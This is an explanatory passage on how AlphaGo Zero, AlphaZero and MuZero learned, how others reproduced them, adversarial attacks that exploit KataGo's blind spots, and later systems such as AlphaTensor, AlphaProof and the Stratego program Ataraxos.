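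The argument against AlphaGo's generality is that people designed how it searched. Programmers knew from decades of experience with board games that it helps to consider the opponent's reply, explore promising moves more deeply and average the results, so AlphaGo did not have to learn this. Schmid traces the combination of search and position scoring back to Alan Turing's chess algorithm of 1950 and to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which already learned its scoring from self-play. Patel made a similar objection in his interview with Jang, saying that AlphaGo seemed less impressive the better he understood it, because its designers had put in "a lot of bias" by building an explicit tree and specifying how to explore it.

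Jang disagreed. He finds it profound that a network with about ten layers can closely approximate the result of a search too large for any computer to complete. That is a good reason to admire the networks, but it doesn't answer Patel's point about the tree, which the designers built in.

The choice of search also reflected what people already knew about Go. Minimax had failed in the game, so AlphaGo's designers used Monte Carlo tree search, which had worked. In chess, minimax does better. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, reports that programs combining a refined form of minimax with small, fast networks can beat Leela Chess Zero, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish, which uses minimax, and 3,444 for Leela. Monte Carlo tree search is not specific to Go, since it clearly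 works in chess too, but it is not necessarily the best search for every game.

The rules and patterns inside AlphaGo's search are specific to Go, but the search method is a general one for problems that a computer can simulate exactly. The method was not learned, however, so it does not meet the stricter standard that Hassabis set at Oxford.

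## What was left when the features, human games and rollouts were taken out?

AlphaGo Zero used no calculated input features, human games or rollouts, yet it was stronger than every earlier AlphaGo. Most of its gain over AlphaGo Lee came from a new network design and training method. AlphaGo Master used the same design and method but kept the features, human games and rollouts, and it was already 1,119 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero was another 327 points stronger.

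One neural network, a tree search and the rules of Go remained. DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and MuZero, which searched without using the rules. For both programs, people still had to decide how to turn each game into numbers, and each game required a separate training run.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero's network has two outputs. The first, p, gives a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing. The second, v, estimates the result for the player to move on a scale from −1 to +1. This single network replaces AlphaGo Fan's separate policy and value networks.

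Training alternated between playing games and learning from them. At every move of a self-play game, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations and turned the visit counts, N, into probabilities:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

For the first 30 moves of each game, the temperature τ was 1, so the program chose moves in proportion to their visit counts, which made the games more varied. After that, τ was close to zero and the program played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search would sometimes try moves with very low priors.

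When a game ended, the program scored it and stored three things for each position: the position itself, the search's probabilities π, and the final result z for the player to move. Training then adjusted the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second is minus the sum, over all moves, of the search's probability for a move times the logarithm of the network's probability for it. This term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The third is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant, c = 0.0001, which discourages the large weights that often go with memorising.

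Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search visits them in the proportions 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The second term is then 1.18. It would reach its minimum, 0.80, if the network's probabilities matched the search proportions, so training shifts probability from the first move to the second. If the network also estimated the position at +0.3 and the player to move went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69, and training lowers the estimate.

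The network learns from the search results, and each improvement in the network makes the next search stronger. Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

The cycle can start from random weights because the rules determine who won a finished game, even while the priors and value estimates are meaningless. The program can learn from those results to judge positions near the end, and the search can then use those judgments to choose moves slightly earlier in the game.

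Every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it replaced that network in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of them. If the two were equally strong, the newer network would win that many by luck about 2% of the time.

The search also became simpler. It chose moves with almost the same formula as AlphaGo Fan's search but evaluated positions with the network alone, which is equivalent to setting λ, the weight of the rollouts, to zero. It added each new position to the tree immediately, whereas AlphaGo Fan's search waited for about 40 visits.

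### What the training took

The first AlphaGo Zero had a network of 20 blocks and trained for three days on 4.9 million self-play games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained over several months. After 72 hours it won 100 games to 0 against the exact version that had played Lee Sedol, with the same two hours of thinking time per player as in that match. The second AlphaGo Zero, which had 40 blocks and played 29 million games over 40 days, reached the rating of 5,185.

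AlphaGo Zero needed no human games and could play a match on one machine with 4 TPUs, but generating its own training games took far more computation. Tian and colleagues note that the total is unknown because DeepMind did not say how many machines played those games. The published figures allow a rough estimate. If a game lasted 200 moves and each search took 0.4 seconds, DeepMind must have kept about 1,500 searches running at once for three days. Together these searches made up to 1.6 trillion network evaluations, a few hundred times the roughly 6 billion needed for AlphaGo Fan's self-play games, which involved no search.

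The program rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training it captured stones greedily, as beginners do, and after 19 hours it used influence and territory and could handle the life and death of groups. It found several standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later favored variations that nobody had known. But it learned to handle ladders only late in training.

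### Where the extra strength came from

AlphaGo Master is the best evidence for separating the causes, since it shared some parts with AlphaGo Lee and others with AlphaGo Zero.

| Step | Elo rating | Gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee to Master | 3,739 to 4,858 | 1,119 | New network design, training method and search |
| AlphaGo Master to Zero | 4,858 to 5,185 | 327 | No calculated features, human games or rollouts |

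More than three quarters of the total gain came in the first step, from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, which still had the hand-made parts. Master was stronger even though it ran on 4 TPUs, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Lee.

DeepMind also measured the effect of the network design separately. It trained four network designs on the same 2 million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero, then gave each one AlphaGo Zero's search and 5 seconds per move. Two had the 12 plain convolutional layers of AlphaGo Lee's design, and two had 20 residual blocks. A residual block adds its input to the output of its two layers, so the layers only have to learn a correction to the input. This makes very deep networks much easier to train. Within each pair, one design used separate networks for moves and values, and the other combined them into one.

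Residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. Combining them saves computation because the search runs only one network per position. Silver and colleagues think it mattered more that learning two tasks at once pushed the network towards a general description of the position that served both. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professional moves but better at predicting who would win.

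Together the design changes added about 1,200 rating points in this test, close to the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. The new training method also contributed, since all four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already played, and AlphaGo Lee's design could not have produced games of that quality by itself. The test measures how much each design gained from good data, but in real training a better network also produces better data. Ratings among such closely related players also tend to be inflated.

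The change to residual blocks also made the network larger, from 12 convolutional layers to 39. Judging from the published layer sizes, AlphaGo Lee's policy and value networks had about 7 million weights each, while AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network had about 23 million and its 40-block network about 46 million.

Igami writes that much of AlphaGo Zero's gain seems to come from its larger network, so its victory over the original AlphaGo isn't necessarily evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of human data. He is right about that comparison, and the network test supports him. But DeepMind also compared a self-taught network with a human-trained one of the same design, and size can't explain the difference between those two.

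*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* concludes from the 2017 results that "none of the human data was necessary". This differs from Igami's point but doesn't contradict it. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could reach superhuman strength without human games, but not how much those games had helped AlphaGo Lee.

The last 327 points are harder to interpret because AlphaGo Zero dropped three parts at once, and DeepMind published no version that dropped only one. The AlphaGo Zero paper also doesn't give the size of AlphaGo Master's network or the length of its training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) add in a footnote to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero both trained for about 100 times as long as AlphaZero took to overtake AlphaGo Lee. That makes a large difference in training time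 less likely, but the network sizes could still have differed.

AlphaGo Zero's lead therefore shows that a strong enough program can do without human games and features, though it doesn't prove that they hold a program back. Rollouts are the clearest example of a component that such a program can do without. Removing them cost AlphaGo 713 Elo points in the 2016 tests, but AlphaGo Zero had a much better value estimate, so rollouts evidently had little to add.

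### What the designers still supplied

Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge that AlphaGo Zero still used. Their test for what belongs on the list is whether someone would have to replace it before the program could learn another two-player game:

- The exact rules. The program received the legal moves in every position, and the search used the rules to work out the result of each move and to score finished games. A game ended after two passes or after 722 moves.
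- A scoring method for training. Self-play games and searches used Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board as alive. Human players normally agree on which stones are dead, and their scoring methods give no clear answer if a game stops before the borders are settled. Matches still used Chinese rules.
- The shape of the board. The network's input was a 19 by 19 grid.
- The symmetries of Go. The program used rotations and reflections in training and search, as AlphaGo Fan had. It also presented every position from the point of view of the player to move, since the colours are interchangeable apart from komi.

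The list is short for a program that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. It doesn't even include the basic rule of thumb that players shouldn't fill their own eyes, so the network had to learn that from its losses.

A stricter list of what was left would also include the convolutional layers and the tree search, the target of Dwarkesh Patel's objection. Convolutional layers treat every point alike and combine information from neighbouring points, which suits Go because its rules are the same all over the board and liberties depend on adjacent points. Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind make this observation in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final AlphaZero paper, published in December 2018.

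The list also omits what the designers had learned from their own experiments, which shaped the training procedure even though the program started from random weights. DeepMind's first attempts at pure self-play had been unstable, so the team knew which approaches to avoid. They tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run.

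Whether what was left counts as knowledge of Go depends on the test. By DeepMind's own test it mostly doesn't, because the program can keep its convolutional layers and tree search when it learns chess. In October 2017 this was still a prediction, because AlphaGo Zero had played only Go.

### AlphaZero: the same method in three games

DeepMind tested the prediction within two months. AlphaZero used AlphaGo Zero's network design and training method for chess, shogi and Go, with a few changes to make it less specific to Go. It predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can be drawn. It no longer used rotations or reflections, because chess and shogi lack Go's symmetry. It also dropped the 400-game contests between networks and always played with the latest network.

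AlphaZero kept the convolutional design for chess and shogi, although it suits Go better. In chess, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, so neighbouring squares matter less than in Go. A pawn's legal moves also depend on its row, so the rules vary across the board.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws |
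| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, the 20-block version | Won 61% |

These times are short because 5,000 TPUs were playing training games in parallel. In chess alone, AlphaZero played 44 million of them.

In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues cite the Go result as evidence that a general approach can match one that exploits symmetry to get eight times as much data. The result only partly supports this. AlphaZero's opponent was the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, not the much stronger 40-day version. Both programs trained for 700,000 steps, but each of AlphaZero's steps used twice as many positions. AlphaZero clearly could do without the symmetries, but it may have needed extra training to compensate.

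The chess and shogi results matter more for judging whether the method was general. The team reused AlphaGo Zero's settings in all three games, apart from the learning-rate schedule and the amount of exploration noise. A procedure developed for Go therefore beat the best specialised chess and shogi programs with almost no adjustment.

People still had to describe each game to the network. The preprint gives the details:

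| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Possible moves in the output | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |

Chess needs more input planes because there are six types of piece, and because some rules depend on facts that the current position doesn't show. A player may castle only if the king and rook have not moved, and a game is drawn if a position occurs three times. The designers therefore added planes for castling rights and repetitions. For the output, they represented each move as a starting square and one of 73 ways of moving, such as three squares diagonally or a particular knight's jump.

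All this comes from the rules of the game and contains no advice on how to play. Its form seems to matter little. When the team replaced the structured output with a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost the same.

The AlphaZero preprint's list of domain knowledge includes the typical number of legal moves, which the AlphaGo Zero paper had left out. The exploration noise depends on this number, so it has to be set for each game. AlphaGo Zero had used the same setting for Go as AlphaZero did, but its designers did not count it as knowledge at the time. Such lists depend partly on what designers notice, and they notice more when they move to a second game.

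AlphaZero is a general method by the definition used here, at least for board games in which both players see everything, but it is not a general system. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go.

### MuZero: a learned model in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search still relied on exact rules to find the next position, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a neural network. Their program, MuZero, has three learned functions:

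s₀ = h(recent positions)

r, s′ = g(s, a)

p, v = f(s)

The function h turns the recent positions into a hidden state, a block of numbers that represents the situation. Given a hidden state s and a possible move a, g predicts the next hidden state s′ and any immediate reward r. The function f then gives the move probabilities and the value, as AlphaZero's network did. To look five moves ahead, MuZero applies g five times, without working out what the board would look like.

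MuZero is trained on real sequences of moves. After each of five steps along a sequence, p should match the search's probabilities, v the eventual result and r the actual reward. The hidden state does not have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero learned to predict the consequences that matter for choosing between moves, so it is slightly misleading to say that it learned the rules of Go.

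In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero with a smaller network, 16 blocks against 20. Its training searches took about a tenth of a second, but with its learned model it still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules, when both had up to 10 seconds per move. Evidently, a strong Go program could also do without exact rules inside its search.

MuZero still relied partly on programmed rules. A conventional program applied the moves in real games, determined the winner, and supplied the legal moves in the current position, though not in the imagined positions deeper in the search. The designers also still chose an encoding for each game. In chess, for example, they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly.

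The learned model allowed MuZero to play Atari games, for which AlphaZero's kind of search would have needed a simulator. Its input was the last 32 screen images and joystick actions. Across 57 games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of a human tester, after subtracting the score of random play from both. It beat the best previous learning program in 42 of them. But it scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the human tester scored 4,753. In that game, a player must do many things correctly before receiving any points.

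Looking ahead also helped much less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this was because the learned model was less accurate for Atari. Even without lookahead, the trained network played well.

MuZero used different settings for Go and Atari. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and the Atari version needed extra layers to shrink the screen images and a discount that made distant rewards count for less. Training used 1,016 TPUs for each board game and 40 for each Atari game, and each game again had its own training run. The main Atari version trained on 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed. A second version, which reused old experience by searching the same positions again with the latest network, trained on 200 million frames per game, or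 about 39 days of play. Its median score was still about seven times the human tester's.

### Adding games with hidden information

AlphaZero and MuZero did not play games with hidden information, such as poker. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that handles games with or without hidden information. The algorithm learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, but replaces Monte Carlo tree search with a search that builds on the one in DeepStack, the poker program.

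The same algorithm reached a high level in chess and Go, and beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and the best program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose position is mostly hidden. But it won only 2 of 400 Go games against AlphaZero, a gap of about 900 Elo points. Schmid and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search is more efficient in games without hidden information, and they attribute the gap to their algorithm's generality.

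In poker, the designers also had to reduce about 20,000 possible bets to four or five at a time. So AlphaZero's strength at Go still depended partly on a search suited to that type of game, even after almost everything specific to Go had been removed.

### Could other people reproduce it?

DeepMind described its methods but did not release the source code or trained networks for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Its claims about how little knowledge the programs needed therefore depended on the descriptions being complete. If the programs had needed undisclosed Go engineering, other teams following the papers should have failed.

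Tian and colleagues succeeded, using 2,000 graphics processors to play ELF OpenGo's training games and eight more to train the network. The program became superhuman after nine days of a 16-day run, which would have taken a single processor nearly 90 years. The version that won all 20 games against professionals was an earlier prototype, and the team changed its code during training, so nobody can reproduce it exactly. The final version, trained without such changes, was about 150 Elo points stronger.

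It is also unclear how smoothly these programs learn. Silver and colleagues report steady progress for AlphaGo Zero, without the forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect, but ELF OpenGo's strength fluctuated considerably during training. A rating based on games between successive versions mostly hid this, because a new version gains points by beating the previous one even if it has become worse against older ones. Comparing many versions with each other showed a clear decline partway through the run.

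Volunteers reproduced the method without a large company's hardware. The Leela Zero project for Go asked people to run training games on their own computers. Its chess counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, went from weak play to beating a human grandmaster by April 2018 and won a cup for leading chess programs in February 2019. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, argue that such a success confirms the method better than running DeepMind's own code would have, because the volunteers had to write the program from the published description. They also say that attempts to copy the original AlphaGo had failed because its human games were hard to obtain. That explanation is doubtful, since DeepMind's KGS games came from a public archive.

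Tencent, a Chinese technology company, released PhoenixGo, another strong Go program based on AlphaGo Zero's design. *Learning to Play* (2026) also describes PolyGames, which applies the approach to Hex, Othello and Havannah. DeepMind's descriptions were evidently complete enough for others to build working programs from them.

Learning Go without human games later took much less computation than it had at first. By Wu's estimate, KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, and it won 500 of their 800 games across two matches. However, part of that efficiency came from Go-specific features and training targets, so KataGo is not a pure reproduction.

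### What each program was given

AlphaGo Lee is not in the table because it had the same kinds of parts as AlphaGo Fan. The entries for MuZero refer to its board-game versions.

| Part | AlphaGo Fan | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated features | Built in | Built in | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Human games | Used in training | Used to start training | Absent | Absent | Absent |
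| Rollouts | Built in, with learned weights | Built in, with learned weights | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Choosing candidate moves and judging positions | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Board symmetries | Built in | Built in | Built in | Absent | Absent |
| Rules inside the search | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Learned, except for legal moves at the root |
| Rules of the real game | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
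| Encoding of positions and moves | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Convolutional design | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Tree search procedure | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| One trained network for several games | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

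## How far did the trained programs and the method carry beyond standard Go?

AlphaGo's trained networks could not play on a smaller board, and similar programs built later lost to strange strategies that human amateurs beat easily. Researchers have extended the method much further, to matrix multiplication, formal mathematics and games with hidden information, but each case required substantial redesign and an exact simulator or checker.

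### A different board, komi or goal

AlphaGo's two deep networks take a 19 by 19 grid as input. Most of their layers could process a board of any size, because each filter covers only a few neighbouring points, but the last layers work only on a 19 by 19 board. In the design that Silver and colleagues describe, the policy network adds a separate learned number to the score of each of the 361 points, and the value network has a layer with a weight for every point of the board. To play on a 9 by 9 board, DeepMind's team would have had to replace those layers and train the networks again on games of that size.

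Adapting to a new komi would have been easier. The rollouts would have worked at once, because the program scores finished games by rule, but the value network had learned to predict the winner with a komi of 7.5. Under Chinese rules the two players' scores normally add up to 361, an odd number, so the margin on the board is odd too. Changing the komi from 7.5 to 6.5 would therefore change the result only when Black leads by 7 points, which would become a win for Black instead of a loss. The old value network would have misjudged only very close games. The team could have rescored its 30 million self-play games with the new komi and retrained the value network in about a week.

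AlphaGo's goal was also fixed. It learned only from wins and losses, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. To make it play for the largest margin, the team would have had to train the value network on final scores instead of wins and losses and change what the search averages.

KataGo shows that one network can cover many of these variations. Wu trained it on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, with komi and several rules varying at random between games. The network receives the komi and the rules as inputs, along with a plane that marks which points are on the board. Some of its layers also average each channel over the whole board and multiply a copy of that average by

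(b − 14) / 10

where b is the width of the board. The factor is −0.5 on the smallest board and +0.5 on the largest, so the same weights can have different effects on different sizes.

Despite this flexibility, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. But Wu had to foresee each variation, give the network an input for it and include it in the training games. He notes that almost all other major copies of AlphaZero for Go worked with only one board size and one set of rules.

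### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's best-known failure happened in standard Go, in its fourth game against Lee Sedol on 13 March 2016. It had won the first three games and seemed to be ahead in this one when Lee, at move 78, wedged a white stone between AlphaGo's black stones in the centre. Professionals later found that the move should have failed against the best reply, but AlphaGo answered badly. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the mistake came at move 79, when the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning, and that this estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

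DeepMind put the chance of a human playing Lee's move at about 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's own move 37. A prior that low would explain why the search had hardly examined the move in advance, but not why AlphaGo kept misjudging the position for several moves after Lee played it. The fault could have been in the value network, the rollouts or the priors for later moves, and a single game isn't enough to tell which.

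### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that played badly but still beat KataGo, whereas Lee had beaten AlphaGo through strong play.

Their attacking program started from random weights and learned much as AlphaZero did, except that it played all its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own policy network, so it searched for moves that KataGo would answer badly rather than for good moves. The researchers could feed positions to that network and see its output, but they did not use its weights. They began with an early version of KataGo. As the attacker improved, they switched to stronger versions and later let KataGo search more.

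The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It took one corner and left stray stones in the areas KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under Tromp-Taylor rules the stray stones counted as alive, so KataGo lost the territory around them. The attack relied on this scoring rule more than on any misjudgment of the fight. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

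They then trained a second attacker against the corrected program, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human can see this coming and save the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

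Extra search reduced the problem but did not remove it. The second attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, but a 97% score against KataGo would give it an absurdly high Elo rating, about 600 points above KataGo's. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones, so ratings from ordinary games could not have revealed KataGo's weakness.

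Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server, and also won after giving it nine handicap stones. He also beat Leela Zero. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but it was never trained against either.

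### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated KataGo, and its win rate recovered to 47%. The attacker still used a ring to win.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in which every point can draw information directly from every other point. They trained new attackers against each program:

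| Program attacked | Repair | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More again, with newer attacks included | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
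| New program | Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of ring. The repairs made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but in only 4% at 4,096. Each repaired program resisted the attacks it had trained against but failed when the ring was larger or the stones inside it had a different shape, changes that make little difference to a human defender.

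Another attacker, which used no ring, won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to recapture at once, but the rule against repeating an earlier position prohibited the move. KataGo has an input plane that marks such prohibited moves. It also has planes for liberties and safe areas but still misjudged the rings, so features designed for Go did not protect it.

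The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause, the explanation KataGo's developer had suggested. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only itself rarely meets positions it has no reason to create, and it can settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails elsewhere. They have not shown this directly, and their results would also fit a more general weakness of deep learning.

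All of these tests concern AlphaGo's successors. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outside researchers could not train an attacker against it. Wang and colleagues describe the closest test, in which another team attacked a private copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee used rollouts and learned from human games, and nobody knows whether this made them harder or easier to fool.

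### The 2026 series against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked professional Go player, won a three-game series 2–1 against the engine KataGo, but not on even terms. PC Gamer reported the result in September under the headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

Shin received two handicap stones in every game, which gave him a lead of about 17 points at the start, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He had five hours per game, with extra time in periods of 30 seconds. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and was not allowed to compute while Shin was thinking. Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. A second Chinese report, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026), gives his chance of winning as 99% at the start of the third game.

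The result still surprised people who follow the game. The same report cites the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which said KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly with this handicap. It also cites the news agency Yonhap, which said few experts expected Shin to win the series.

Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, avoided fights where he could, and protected his lead. Because this strategy didn't involve rings, the series is evidence about KataGo's advantage in ordinary play, which seems to be around two stones for the best human under these time limits. Three games are too few to measure it precisely, since a player who wins only 30% of such games would still win a three-game series 22% of the time.

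Pelrine beat KataGo without a handicap, by using its blind spot, years before Shin did. PC Gamer nevertheless calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. It dates his win to 21 July, the day of the third game, but he had also won the second game two days earlier.

### What happened to the method outside board games

DeepMind later applied the method to practical problems. Dean writes that MuZero's approach improved video compression at YouTube and memory allocation on computer chips by about 4% each. DeepMind also built specialised versions of AlphaGo's approach for other fields. Dean cautions that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, does not seem to descend from AlphaGo despite the similar name.

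The table compares three later systems with the AlphaGo family, followed by the language models of 2026.

| System | What it kept | What people redesigned | Exact simulator or checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Policy and value network, tree search, learning from its own results | The problem as a one-player game, the network, the choice of candidate moves | Yes, arithmetic |
| AlphaProof | The same, after training on human examples | Proof steps as moves, a language model as the network, a search that handles several subgoals | Yes, the Lean proof checker |
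| Ataraxos | Self-play from a random start, policy and value network, lookahead | The learning rule, the search, a network that guesses hidden pieces | Yes, a fast simulator |
| Language models | Imitation of people, then reinforcement learning | Almost everything else | For some tasks |

### Matrix multiplication and formal proofs

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, published in 2022, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The standard method for two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but uses more additions. This helps when the entries are themselves large matrices, because adding them takes less computation than multiplying them.

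To use AlphaGo's method, the researchers first had to turn this problem into a game. A three-dimensional grid of numbers, T, represents the multiplication task. In each move, the program chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts their product:

T ← T − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

The entry of u ⊗ v ⊗ w at position (i, j, k) is uᵢ × vⱼ × wₖ. If the program reaches a grid of zeros, its moves describe a correct method with one multiplication per move. The program loses one point for each move, so it learns to finish in as few moves as possible.

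AlphaTensor can have more than a trillion possible moves, too many to give each one a probability as AlphaGo did, so its network generated a sample of candidate moves for the search to compare. The researchers also designed a new network for these grids and created practice problems with known answers by multiplying random lists together and adding up the results. These examples partly served the purpose that human games had served for AlphaGo Fan, but they needed no human experts.

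AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. The new method works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. A computer can check it exactly using only ordinary algebra.

AlphaProof applied the approach to mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A position was a statement that remained to be proved, a move was a proof step, and Lean calculated what was left to prove after each move. AlphaProof's search therefore used Lean in the way that AlphaGo's search used the rules of Go.

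The search needed one important change because a proof step can split a statement into several parts, all of which must be proved, whereas a Go player needs only one good move in each position. DeepMind's team therefore built a search that judged such a step by its hardest remaining part.

AlphaProof also returned to training on human examples. Its network was a language model trained first on text and code, then on proofs that people had written in Lean. It then learned by reinforcement from millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and their combined score reached silver-medal level. People translated the competition problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while human competitors had nine hours in total.

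### Ataraxos and games with hidden information

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. AlphaGo's search can't be used here because it requires the exact position. DeepStack's kind of search works with hidden cards in Texas hold'em, where a player has one of 1,326 possible hands, but the computation it requires grows with the number of possibilities.

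Bluffing makes the problem harder. In Go, the best move is the one that leads to the best position, but in Stratego the value of attacking with a weak piece depends on how often the player would have made the same attack with a strong one, because that determines what the opponent should believe.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned from self-play without human games and uses one network to suggest moves and predict results. A second network chooses the starting arrangement, and a third, the belief network, estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The belief network could learn from self-play because the true identity of every piece in those games was available.

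Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate plausible sets of hidden pieces. It plays out the candidate moves in each one and estimates how good they are. Then it adjusts its move probabilities as a single training step would, but only for this decision, and draws a move from the new probabilities. These are usually still spread over several moves, so its play is harder to predict.

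The training rule also had to change, because with hidden information self-play can go round in circles, as each strategy gives way to one that beats it. The team started with large updates to the network and made them smaller as training went on, while also reducing a penalty that kept the strategy from becoming too extreme. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that Ataraxos played 163 million training games and needed 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train the belief network. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, used 1,024 of Google's chips for two to three months and played about 34 times as many games.

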